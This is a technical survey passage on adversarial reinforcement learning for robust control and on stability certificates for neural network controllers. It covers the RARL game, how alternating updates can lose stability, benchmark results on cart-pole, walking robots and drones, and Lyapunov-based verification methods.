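Random disturbances rarely produce the sequence of pushes that destabilises a control loop, whether in training or in testing. Adversarial training therefore adds a second policy that learns harmful disturbances while the controller learns to withstand them. In simulation, this often improves the controller's performance against the adversary. It improves performance less reliably under other kinds of disturbance, and it does not provide a proof that a neural network controller is stable.

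### A game between controller and disturbance

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treated modelling errors as extra forces on the machine and trained a neural network to choose those forces. Their method, RARL, looks for a controller $\pi$ and an adversary $\nu$ that solve

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t,w_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ picks the command $u_t$, $\nu$ picks the disturbance $w_t$, and $c$ is the cost of one step. Solving such a game exactly takes far too long for continuous commands, so RARL alternates. It updates the controller for several rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then updates the adversary while the controller stays fixed, and repeats. Against a single fixed adversary, the controller could simply learn to counter that adversary's particular pushes.

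Training against an adversary comes from the $H_\infty$ game described earlier, which penalizes the adversary by $\gamma^2$ per unit of disturbance energy. If the total cost from rest, minus that penalty, stays at or below zero for every disturbance, the $L_2$ gain is at most $\gamma$. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) instead limits the adversary's force, and with a limit of zero it reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same two-player game.

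In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated machines using trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. On a cart-pole, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to keep it from falling.

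When tested without a disturbance, the best RARL policy and the best ordinary policy both scored 1,000 on this machine. RARL policies performed better than ordinary ones when masses were changed and against newly trained adversaries. But the ordinary policies had trained without any disturbance, so the experiments could not show whether training against a learned adversary is better than training with random noise.

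### How alternating updates can lose stability

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the alternating scheme to linear systems with quadratic costs, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. Even there, it can make a stable system unstable. Their example has one variable:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,$$

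with a cost of $x^2+u^2-2.0736\,w^2$ per step. Write the controller as $u=kx$ and the adversary as $w=\ell x$. (Zhang and colleagues define both gains with the opposite sign.) Without a disturbance, the loop is stable for any $k$ between about 3.8 and 8.2. At the equilibrium of the game, $k$ is 5.50.

Suppose training starts from $k=4.6$ with no disturbance. The deviation then shrinks to 63% of its size at every step. But at this gain the worst disturbance adds about 3.6 units of cost per unit of its energy, while the penalty on that energy is only 2.07 per unit. The adversary can therefore always gain by making the disturbance larger, so its problem has no solution and its updates make the loop unstable. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen even with a step size of $10^{-10}$, so smaller steps do not help.

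Training can also destabilise the loop when it starts from a better gain. At $k=6.6$, the worst disturbance adds only 1.9 units of cost per unit of energy, and the loop remains stable as the adversary's updates converge to $\ell=2.56$. But if the controller then trains against this fixed adversary for long enough, its own updates destabilise the loop.

This happens because the penalty on the disturbance is subtracted from the controller's cost. With $\ell$ fixed at 2.56, the cost of each step is $(k^2-12.6)\,x^2$. This is negative when $k$ is below about 3.5, so the controller can lower its total cost by letting the deviation persist. The total decreases without bound as $k$ falls toward 2.9, where the loop becomes unstable.

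Zhang and colleagues prevent both failures with a condition on the starting controller and a different update rule. The initial controller must be robustly stabilising, which means that the loop is stable without a disturbance and its $L_2$ gain from $w$ to the combined size of $x$ and $u$ is below the square root of the disturbance penalty weight, here 1.44. In the example, this requires $k$ between about 4.95 and 6.66. For larger systems, a designer who knows the model can check the condition by solving a matrix inequality.

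The new rule computes the adversary's best response afresh after every single controller update. It also limits the controller's step size to

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{2\,\|R_u+B^T\tilde P B\|},$$

where $R_u$ is the weight on the command and $\tilde P$ comes from the Riccati equation for the worst disturbance. At $k=6.6$ the limit is about 0.018, and a step of that size moves the gain to 5.8, well inside the robustly stabilising range. Zhang and colleagues prove that every controller along the way stays robustly stabilising and that the sequence converges to the equilibrium. By the small-gain theorem, each of these controllers also withstands every state-dependent disturbance smaller than 0.69 times the combined size of $x$ and $u$, even a nonlinear one.

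The failure at $k=6.6$ depends on the credit for disturbance energy. RARL's force limit does not create this credit, so the analysis does not predict that RARL must fail this way on a cart-pole. It does show that a stable starting point and small steps are not enough to guarantee stability in general. It may also help explain why RARL often went unstable during training in the 2020 benchmark. Zhang and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when training uses sampled runs instead of exact gradients.

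### Adversaries that overpower the controller

Pinto and colleagues had already warned that very large forces make learning unstable, because an adversary with enough force can always prevent the policy from completing the task. According to Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, the danger is greatest for machines that are hard to stabilise, where a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stabilising controller. Training against such an adversary can reduce robustness.

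Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, try to solve this with a method called CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training). The adversary maximises

$$\ln\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\ln J_1-\ln J_2,$$

where $J_1$ is the accumulated cost and $J_2$ the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. It gains from a bigger push only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance. The controller still minimises the ordinary cost $J_1$.

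In a linear loop that starts at rest, doubling the disturbance quadruples both the cost and the disturbance energy, so the adversary can raise their ratio only by choosing a more harmful pattern. If the machine starts away from its target, the cost stays positive as the disturbance shrinks to zero, and the ratio grows without bound. An offset of 1 in the denominators of the update weakens the adversary's incentive to shrink the disturbance.

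CoDRA worked well on a double pendulum, two linked poles balanced on a cart. Lee and Lee trained 20 policies per method with an adversary limited to 5 newtons, then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force to the upper link. At 4 newtons, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs with CoDRA and in 54 to 100% with the main baselines, which included RARL and randomised masses.

Some of this advantage has little to do with robustness. Without any disturbance, CoDRA's cost was 0.08, about one thirtieth that of ordinary policies trained with the same underlying algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Each run started within 0.01 of upright, so the ordinary policies' much higher cost suggests that many had not learned to balance reliably. CoDRA may have helped by making training succeed.

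### New adversaries

A controller can do well against the adversary it trained with and still fail against another. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, and made the test fairly demanding by preparing a separate attack for each policy.

Their version of PPO, OA-PPO, has no adversary network. It learns a second value function alongside the usual one, which estimates the reward still to come if somebody alters every later command in the most harmful way:

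$$Q_{\text{adv}}(x,u)=r(x,u)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(x',u'+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ discounts later rewards, and $x'$ and $u'$ are the next state and command. The budget $\epsilon$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 across tasks, on a scale where a full command is 1. The policy update combines the ordinary advantage with $Q_{\text{adv}}$, giving each a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. This avoids alternating between two networks, but each update must still search for the worst $\delta$.

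The table compares rewards on three simulated walking robots for OA-PPO, plain PPO, and PPO trained under random changes to its commands. Higher rewards are better. The strongest attack used a new $Q_{\text{adv}}$ learned for the policy being tested.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Random changes | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 2964 | 2429 | −114 |
| | PPO with noise | 2760 | 2387 | 58 |
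| | OA-PPO | 3135 | 2588 | 523 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 1319 |
| | PPO with noise | 4366 | 4393 | 899 |
| | OA-PPO | 4705 | 4650 | 1936 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3180 | 2916 | 1473 |
| | PPO with noise | 3108 | 2951 | 1773 |
| | OA-PPO | 3413 | 3379 | 2575 |

OA-PPO had the highest reward in every column, so it gained robustness without giving up nominal performance. The Walker2d results also show that random tests can be misleading. Noise-trained PPO lost no reward under random changes but lost 79% under the strongest attack, more than plain PPO lost.

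The improvement under attack is clear only on Hopper, where OA-PPO's lead over noise-trained PPO is more than three times the uncertainty from the limited number of training runs. On Walker2d, its lead over plain PPO is about the same size as that uncertainty. OA-PPO also remains vulnerable to the strongest attack, which removed 83% of its reward on Ant and 59% on Walker2d. Although the attack was new for each policy, it followed the same principle as the training.

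Nie and colleagues also tested policies trained alongside an explicit attacker, this time using TD3, a refinement of DDPG. On Ant, these policies scored 705 without an attack, compared with 5,548 for plain TD3. On HalfCheetah, another running robot, they scored lower than plain TD3 even under the strongest attack (676 compared with 2,941). On Walker2d and Hopper, they withstood the attack somewhat better than plain TD3 but scored lower without it. Training against a learned opponent can therefore greatly lower a policy's score without making it more robust.

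Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, used PPO to steer a simulated 4.9 kg aircraft along a looping path in wind. During training, an adversary changed six aerodynamic coefficients, within limits on size and rate of change taken from flight data. For comparison, they trained other PPO policies with random changes inside the same limits. They then tested all the policies against an adversary that had trained against a separate model-based controller.

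| Training | Updates | Mean path error | Maximum path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Each row is an average over four policies, each flown 1,000 times. All four policies from the long adversarial runs had a smaller average maximum error than any noise-trained policy, which is good evidence that adversarial training also helps against an adversary not encountered in training. After the short runs, adversarial training gave the worst results, probably because the controller had not yet learned to fly the path while an adversary was interfering. A designer who can train only briefly might be better off using random noise.

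Marquis and colleagues then trained a PPO policy against an adversary for 1,000 updates and compared it with the model-based controller. The PPO policy's mean error was 2.29 metres under random changes and 2.77 metres under adversarial ones. The model-based controller's mean error was 4.98 metres under random changes and 5.96 metres under adversarial ones. Both controllers' mean errors were about 20% larger when an adversary chose the changes, even though the limits on the changes were the same.

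That increase probably understates the PPO policy's worst case, because the adversary had not trained against this policy. Attacks tailored to each controller produced far larger increases in the 2020 benchmark, although it also used different machines and disturbances.

Training with random disturbances offers less protection against attacks that target the policy. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO policy on simulated lunar landings with random forces and engine faults, then froze it and trained an adversary against it. The adversary significantly reduced landing precision without exceeding the limits used in the random training. Training the policy further against the adversary improved precision under strong disturbances but reduced it under some weaker ones. The researchers call the results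 preliminary and suggest mixing nominal, random and adversarial runs throughout training.

### Larger disturbances

Tests beyond the training range are rarer. The best example for a drone is *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025), which trained a small simulated quadrotor to follow a moving target while an adversary applied forces along three axes. The adversary incurred a penalty of $\eta^2$ per unit of disturbance energy, as in $H_\infty$ control. During training, the algorithm raised $\eta$ when the estimated value of the game was positive and lowered it when the value was negative, so it searched for a low gain without a preset penalty.

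The ordinary policies, including PPO and DDPG, trained in random disturbances of up to 5 m/s. All policies then flew 500 test flights in random wind with no adversary. The table gives the mean position error on one of three test paths.

| Maximum wind speed | Adversarial training | DDPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.17 m | 0.13 m | 0.91 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.16 m | 1.16 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.22 m | 0.23 m | 1.50 m |
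| 20 m/s | 0.22 m | 0.37 m | 1.60 m |

The adversarially trained policy was slightly less accurate than DDPG in light wind and more accurate in the strongest wind. Its position error hardly changed, but its cost rose from −9.2 to −5.0. Costs can be negative because every step earns a fixed bonus. The cost also varied much more between flights, so some flights probably ended early or triggered the large penalty for flipping over or losing the target.

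It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the adversary itself and how much from training on stronger disturbances. Lee and Lee kept the disturbances small when training the ordinary policies, because stronger ones had prevented those policies from learning to fly well. The PPO results are the least informative about robustness, because PPO tracked poorly even in the lightest wind.

The wind speeds may also overstate the difficulty. In Huang's simulations, every controller lost control of a drone of about the same weight in a 12 m/s wind. If the adversarially trained policy could control its drone in a 20 m/s wind with an error of 0.22 metres, the wind in its simulation probably pushed on the drone much less than real air would.

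On the double pendulum, CoDRA's advantage narrowed sharply just outside the training limit of 5 newtons. At 6 newtons its policies fell in 78% of runs, compared with 87 to 100% for the main baselines. Its average cost was 7.29, against 8.01 for RARL, a difference smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

### Other kinds of disturbance

The single-pendulum results from the same study are more relevant to the cart-pole. Here the adversary could push on the pole with at most 2.5 newtons. The table lists average costs without a disturbance, under a constant 6-newton force, and for the most harmful of 15 combinations of changed cart and pole masses.

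| DDPG trained with | No disturbance | Constant 6 N force | Worst change of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

RARL performed almost the same as ordinary training. Training with random masses gave the best result for changed masses but the worst for a constant force. CoDRA was second best for changed masses, but it tripled the cost when there was no disturbance. Lee and Lee conclude that their method helps mainly where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage, which was not the case on this easier machine.

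The constant force is also a mild attack for its size, because it doesn't grow with the deviation and the pole can lean into it.

RAP (robust reinforcement learning using adversarial populations) trains one controller against several adversaries to keep it from specialising in any one of them, but the controller can still specialise in one kind of disturbance. In the cart-pole tests by Yuan and colleagues, the adversaries acted only on the controller's command, and the controller performed better with noise in the command than with a changed pole length.

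A force on the cart can affect the pole's angle as a wrong pole length would, but it also accelerates the cart, which a wrong length does not do near upright. So no number of adversaries acting only through the command can reproduce this error. If the designer knows which parameter is uncertain, a simpler remedy is to train on poles of many lengths, which helped PPO in the same tests.

### Lower cost and loss of stability

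Adversarial training can greatly reduce a controller's cost under attack and still leave the loop unstable. In the one-variable system from earlier sections, $\dot x=x+u+w$ with $|w|\le2.5|x|$, LQR's gain of 3 leads to a cost of about 264,000 over ten seconds under the worst disturbance. If adversarial training raised the gain to 3.4, that cost would fall by 99.8% to 465, but the deviation would still grow by about 10% a second. The deviation shrinks only if the gain is above 3.5, and the ten-second cost does not indicate whether the gain has passed that threshold.

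Discounting also hides slow divergence. Lee and Lee discount the cost for their single-pendulum policies by 1% per step, at 25 steps a second. With that discount, a quadratic cost summed over an infinite run stays finite even if the deviation grows by up to 13% a second. OA-PPO's convergence theorem also concerns discounted reward, so reaching the optimum it describes would not by itself prove that a machine returns to its target.

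Despite the link to $H_\infty$ control, training against an adversary does not establish a worst-case bound, because an $L_2$ gain is a maximum over all disturbances and a trained adversary supplies only one strategy. If the game's value against that adversary is at or below zero, the ratio of cost to disturbance energy is at most $\eta^2$ for its disturbances, but another adversary might achieve a higher ratio. Lee and Lee state that CoDRA provides no formal $H_\infty$ guarantee. Obtaining a guarantee after such training requires a separate step to verify a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, over a whole region.

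In the quadrotor study, Lee and Lee also report an "$H_\infty$ norm", which they calculated by dividing cost by disturbance energy during the test flights. For the adversarially trained policy on the first path, this ratio fell from 247 in winds of up to 5 m/s to 59 in winds of up to 15 m/s. A true worst-case ratio could not fall when the wind limit is raised, because every wind allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one.

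## Proofs of stability for neural network policies

A certificate, such as a Lyapunov function that decreases under every allowable disturbance, also covers disturbances that an adversary never found. It gives an upper bound on how bad the worst case can be, and an attack gives a lower bound. The gap between the two bounds is the remaining uncertainty about the worst case.

A certificate guarantees stability only if its assumptions about the machine and the disturbance hold. Its condition is also hard to check for a neural network. Some methods avoid the check by building policies that satisfy the condition whatever their weights are. Others train a policy and then verify it.

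### Projecting the command onto a safe set

Donti and colleagues prove stability before training starts. They design a robust LQR for the NLDI and require the network's actions to decrease the LQR's Lyapunov function, $V=x^TPx$.

The matrix condition for robust LQR contains products of two unknowns, the gain $K$ and $S=P^{-1}$. Writing $Y=-KS$ removes the products and gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} AS+SA^T+BY+Y^TB^T+GG^T+\alpha S & (CS+DY)^T \\ CS+DY & -I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0, \qquad S \succ 0 .$$

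The unknowns $S$ and $Y$ now appear linearly, so a semidefinite program (an optimisation over matrices with limits on their eigenvalues) can find them. The designer then computes $P=S^{-1}$ and $K=-YS^{-1}$.

At run time the controller knows $x$ and $P$, and only the command is free:

$$\dot V = 2x^TP(Ax+Bu)+2x^TPGw .$$

As in the design of robust LQR, the worst disturbance points along $G^TPx$, which makes the last term $2\|G^TPx\|\,\|Cx+Du\|$. Requiring $\dot V\le-\alpha V$ even in this case gives the set of safe commands:

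$$2x^TPBu+2\|G^TPx\|\,\|Cx+Du\| \le -x^T(2PA+\alpha P)x .$$

The left-hand side is a linear function of $u$ plus the length of another linear function of $u$, so the set is convex. It is never empty because it contains robust LQR's command, $-Kx$. The policy replaces the network's output $\hat u$ with the nearest safe command. The proof holds for any network weights, including those at every step of training.

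If $D=0$, the safe set is a half-space and the projection has a simple formula. Let $\eta=2B^TPx$ and $\zeta=-x^T(2PA+\alpha P)x-2\|G^TPx\|\,\|Cx\|$. Then

$$u=\hat u-\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\eta^T\hat u-\zeta}{\eta^T\eta}\right)\eta ,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

For example, take the cart without a pole, $\ddot p=u+w$, with $|w|\le0.2|p|$ and velocity $v$. With a control weight of 100, LQR's command was $-0.1p-0.447v$, and the disturbance $w=0.2p$ made the cart diverge. A valid Lyapunov function for this problem is $V=p^2+(p+v)^2$ with $\alpha=0.2$, since the linear controller $u=-1.2(p+v)$ satisfies the condition for every allowable disturbance. The safe commands are those with

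$$2(p+v)\,u \le 1.8p^2-2.2(p+v)^2-0.4\,|p|\,|p+v| .$$

Suppose a network had learned LQR's rule exactly. The projection would change its commands as follows.

| Position and velocity | Network's command | Largest safe command | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 and 0.5 | −0.32 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.12 |

In the first row, $\eta=2$ and $\zeta=-0.8$. The ReLU term is $(-0.2+0.8)/4=0.15$, and the projection subtracts $0.15\times2=0.3$ from the network's command. In the last row, the cart is already returning, so the projection leaves the command unchanged.

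When the policy outputs a single command, an active projection returns $\zeta/\eta$ regardless of the network's output, so the network learns nothing from that state. On the quadrotor, the projection fixes only one combination of the two thrusts, and the network still sets the other.

If $D\neq0$, the safe set has a curved boundary and the projection needs an iterative solver. Donti and colleagues obtain the gradients for training by differentiating the equations that the solution satisfies, which avoids differentiating through every iteration.

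### Where the projection's guarantee stops

For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the guarantee covers only the largest level set of $V$ that fits inside the box where the disturbance bound holds. The safe set also does not account for motor limits. In the one-variable system $\dot x=x+u+w$ with $|w|\le2.5|x|$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a safe command must have magnitude at least $3.55|x|$. A motor limited to commands of magnitude 1 can deliver that only while $|x|$ is below 0.28.

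The derivation also assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. With the gain of 3.55, the one-variable system tolerates update intervals of up to 0.43 seconds under the worst disturbance, so the benchmark's steps of 0.02 and 0.05 seconds would be short enough. But the safe set contains some extreme commands that are safe only for an instant. For the cart at $p=1$ and $v=-0.99$, a command of −1,000 satisfies the condition because it makes $V$ fall at that moment. Holding it for 0.02 seconds, however, raises $V$ from 1 to about 400.

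The projection may also correct policies that are already stable. By the small-gain theorem, gains of 0.3 on position and 0.775 on velocity keep the cart stable for every disturbance smaller than $0.3|p|$. At $p=1$ and $v=0.5$, these gains give a command of −0.69, which the projection would change to −1.25, or to −1.03 even with $\alpha$ close to zero. Proving that these gains are stable requires a different Lyapunov function from the one the designer fixed in advance. Such unnecessary corrections may partly explain why the projection raised MBP's average cost in the benchmark.

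*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a wrapper that, at each step, applies either the unmodified command of a trained PPO or TD3 policy or the command of a fallback controller already proved to reach the goal. It chooses between them using a random draw and the value estimate learned in training. The wrapper needs no model or optimisation at run time, and under the paper's assumptions the combination inherits the fallback's goal-reaching property. If the fallback has no proof under worst-case disturbances, the wrapper does not provide one.

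### A nonlinear version with an adjustable gain

Urieli proposes a projection for machines with approximately polynomial dynamics. The framework enforces a limit $\gamma$ on the $L_2$ gain, and the designer can adjust $\gamma$ to trade robustness against average performance.

The standard nonlinear $H_\infty$ condition shows how such a projection can work. Write the dynamics as $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+k(x)w$ and measure the output by $x^TQx+u^TRu$. The gain is at most $\gamma$ if some nonnegative function $V$, zero at the target, satisfies

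$$\dot V \le \gamma^2\|w\|^2-x^TQx-u^TRu$$

for every $w$. The disturbance that comes closest to violating this is $w=k^T\nabla V/(2\gamma^2)$, and inserting it gives

$$\nabla V^T(f+gu)+\frac{\|k^T\nabla V\|^2}{4\gamma^2}+x^TQx+u^TRu \le 0 .$$

The safe set is again convex in $u$. The term $u^TRu$ also excludes very strong commands, which the NLDI projection allows.

In the one-variable system with weights 3 and 1, using $V=5x^2$ and limiting the $L_2$ gain to $\gamma=2$ permits any feedback gain between 2.6 and 7.4, while $\gamma=1.5$ permits only feedback gains between 4.1 and 5.9. A tighter limit therefore leaves the network less room to lower its average cost. However, limiting the $L_2$ gain does not give the same guarantee as the NLDI projection. A feedback gain of 2.6 satisfies $\gamma=2$, yet the loop diverges under the state-dependent disturbance $w=2.5x$.

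Finding $V$ for a polynomial system is harder than solving one matrix inequality. The equations for the cart-pole and the quadrotor also contain sines and cosines, so the error of the polynomial approximation needs its own bound. Urieli presented the theory while the experiments were under way, so the expected performance gain over the linear projection remains a hypothesis.

### Checking that the state cannot leave a box

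Wang, Weng and Daniel check a finished policy instead of restricting it. Their method, in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, applies to a linear model with bounded modelling errors and a disturbance that never exceeds a fixed size but may continue forever. They split the policy into a linear part that stabilises the model and a remainder, and then proceed as follows:

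1. Guess a box that contains all measurements.
2. Use a verifier for neural networks to bound the remainder for every measurement in the box.
3. Treat the remainder as a further disturbance, and calculate the largest measurements that all the disturbances together could cause.
4. If these fit inside the box, the machine can never leave it. If not, enlarge the box and repeat.

Consider $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+r(x_t)+w_t$, starting at zero, where $r$ is the remainder and $|w_t|\le1$. Without $r$, the disturbance can move the state by at most $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$. Suppose the verifier shows that $|r|\le0.3$ throughout the guessed box $|x|\le3$. Then $|x|$ never exceeds $2\times1.3=2.6$, which is inside the box. If the remainder could reach 0.6, the bound would be 3.2, and the verifier would have to try a larger box.

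The method proves that the state stays bounded but not that it returns to the target. This weaker guarantee does not require a smooth policy, so the method works even for networks that choose among a few discrete force levels.

Wang, Weng and Daniel applied it to a PPO-trained cart-pole policy with 16 neurons per hidden layer. They added a quadratic cost to the reward to get a more stable policy, because many policies with a perfect training reward had failed in longer runs.

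The disturbance in the test was an error in the measured pole angle. The certificate showed that errors of up to 0.074 degrees could never tilt the pole by more than 0.7 degrees. A conventional robustness proof, which uses only the network's steepest slope, could not cover errors above 0.014 degrees.

The same study measured how far random tests and attacks fall short of the worst case. With random measurement errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the largest tilt in a million time steps, more than five hours of simulated balancing, was 0.073 degrees. A designed attack of 2,500 steps, with errors of the same size, tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees. The attack was calculated from the loop's response to a single error, which determines how much an error at each earlier step contributes to the final tilt. Each error was given the sign that made its contribution positive, which excited the loop's natural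 oscillation. The worst case for errors of this size is therefore between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees, at least six times the largest tilt in the random test.

These figures are for a linear model of the cart-pole. When Wang, Weng and Daniel estimated the model from 100 short simulated episodes, the certified limits were close to those for the true linear model. However, they estimated the modelling error by resampling the data, so this certificate holds only with high probability.

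### Policies that are stable by design

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a controller that already stabilises the machine and adds a learned correction. An observer, such as LQG's Kalman filter, predicts each measurement from its copy of the model. The network receives only the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, and its output is added to the base controller's command.

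For a linear machine with an exact model, such a correction cannot destabilise the loop. The estimation error $\tilde x$ evolves as

$$\tilde x_{t+1}=(A-LC)\,\tilde x_t+w_t-Lv_t ,$$

where $L$ is the observer's gain and $v_t$ the measurement noise. The added command does not appear in this equation, because it moves the machine and its copy equally. The network therefore cannot influence its own input, and the correction creates no new feedback loop. As long as the network is itself a stable system, everything downstream of it stays stable.

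Control engineers call this structure a Youla parameterisation. In the linear case, it can in principle represent every controller that makes trajectories from different starting points converge and that responds smoothly to disturbances. For the network, Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a network with memory that is stable for any choice of weights. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the combination, called Youla-REN, without extra constraints.

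If the model is wrong, the added command moves the machine and its copy differently, which brings back the feedback loop. For such cases, Barbara and colleagues limit how strongly the network can react and use the small-gain theorem to prove stability.

The test system was a linearised cart-pole with a 10-metre pole, a 1 kg cart and a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The base controller was an LQG design for a pole mass of 0.2 kg, with a filter chosen to keep the loop stable over the whole range. Each training batch contained 64 random pole masses. The main comparison was with a residual policy that added a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to the same base controller. The LSTM acted directly on the measurements and had no stability constraint.

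The Youla-REN policies converged smoothly and stayed stable in runs much longer than those in training. Their cost was close to that of a fixed-gain LQG controller given the true mass. The residual LSTMs often converged to unstable policies. One performed well over most of the mass range but failed with light poles, where its motion was almost the same as Youla-REN's over the training horizon and then diverged. LSTMs without a base controller were even less reliable, and the best of them also became unstable in longer runs.

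The structure of a policy matters as much as its stability guarantee. Barbara and colleagues also trained a network that had a proof of stability but acted on raw measurements, and it performed far worse than the Youla version, which acts on prediction errors. The command affects prediction errors much less than it affects raw measurements, so the small-gain theorem permits the Youla version to react more strongly. With their settings, it could react more than 200 times as strongly, after accounting for the scaling of the filters.

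This is a favourable setting for Youla-REN because the machine is linear and the base controller already covers every mass. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that longer training and more tuning might produce stable LSTMs too. They trained all policies by gradient descent through the dynamics, as in MBP, so the comparison is not direct evidence about PPO. The theory is also weaker for nonlinear machines with incomplete measurements. Two runs under the same disturbance can settle into different motions there, although both stay within a tube around the undisturbed trajectory.

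A policy that is stable by design can still have a tiny stability margin. On Doyle's LQG plant, Youla-REN approached the optimal cost and remained stable in long runs, while residual policies did not. But the stability guarantee assumes an exact model, and a near-optimal Youla-REN policy is probably as fragile as the near-optimal policies Venkataraman and Seiler found for this plant.

### Verifying a region of the state space

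A computer search can verify more general Lyapunov functions on nonlinear equations. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak did this for a pendulum in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. Their pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is half a metre long, and its motor can barely hold it horizontal. A disturbance $d$ of up to 10% of the motor's maximum torque acts at every step. The certificate has to show that the state never leaves a level set of $V$, and that inside this set

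$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k) \le \gamma^2 d_k^2-\|e_k\|^2 ,$$

where $e_k$ contains the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Adding up the steps shows that the $L_2$ gain is at most $\gamma$.

The method trains the controller and a neural network for $V$ together, using a gradient search to find the hardest cases. A program called α,β-CROWN then divides the region into boxes and computes a guaranteed bound for the conditions on each box, splitting any box whose bound is too loose. The proof uses the time-stepped equations, so it does not need to assume continuous control.

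The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity (radians times radians per second). The last column is for a different disturbance, an error of up to 25% in the command.

| Method | Area, 10% torque disturbance | Time | Area, 25% command error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, initial controller | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and same $V$ | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 |
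| α,β-CROWN, trained $V$ | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained $V$ and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 |

The first two rows describe the same controller and the same $V$, so the 51-fold difference in area comes entirely from the method of proof. Matrix inequalities replace the sine and the torque limit with cruder linear bounds, as the projection by Donti and colleagues does with the nonlinear terms of the cart-pole. A small certified region can therefore result from the method of proof rather than from the controller.

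On this small system, the gradient search and the verifier gave similar limits. For the trained controller, the search found no violation up to an area of 13.1, and the verifier could certify an area of 12.5. For the initial controller, both limits were 8.2.

The gain bound of $\gamma=100$ is weak. For a steady disturbance of 0.075 newton-metres, it allows a typical deviation of 7.5, which would be more than a full turn if it were all in the angle. The guarantee that the pendulum stays inside the certified region is more useful, but the certified areas are slightly overstated because they include any pendulum state for which the proof covers at least one setting of the controller's two internal variables.

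Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, extend the search to larger machines and to disturbances whose permitted size $\epsilon(x)$ depends on the state. For dynamics $\dot x=f(x,u)+Gw$, they insert the worst disturbance in the same way as the projection does, and check that

$$\nabla V^Tf(x,\pi(x))+\|G^T\nabla V\|\,\epsilon(x)<0$$

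outside a small ball around the target. This proves that the state ends up close to the target, and possibly not exactly at it. If a designer can bound the modelling error as a function of the state, the same check covers that error.

On the pendulum, the learned controller's guaranteed region filled 72% of the state space considered, compared with 23% for LQR. From 200 starting points on the edge of that region, the learned controller also used 28% less control effort than LQR and settled sooner. Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together can therefore provide a stability certificate without worsening performance.

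Verification time grows quickly with the number of state variables. The times below are for the slowest part of the check, run on one graphics card with the smallest network for $V$.

| Machine | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

Each added pair of state variables multiplied the verification time by more than the previous pair did, and the last pair multiplied it by 68. A quadrotor that flies in three dimensions has twelve state variables. If each further pair also multiplied the time by 68, verifying one would take about five years on the same hardware.

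### ContractionPPO's certificate

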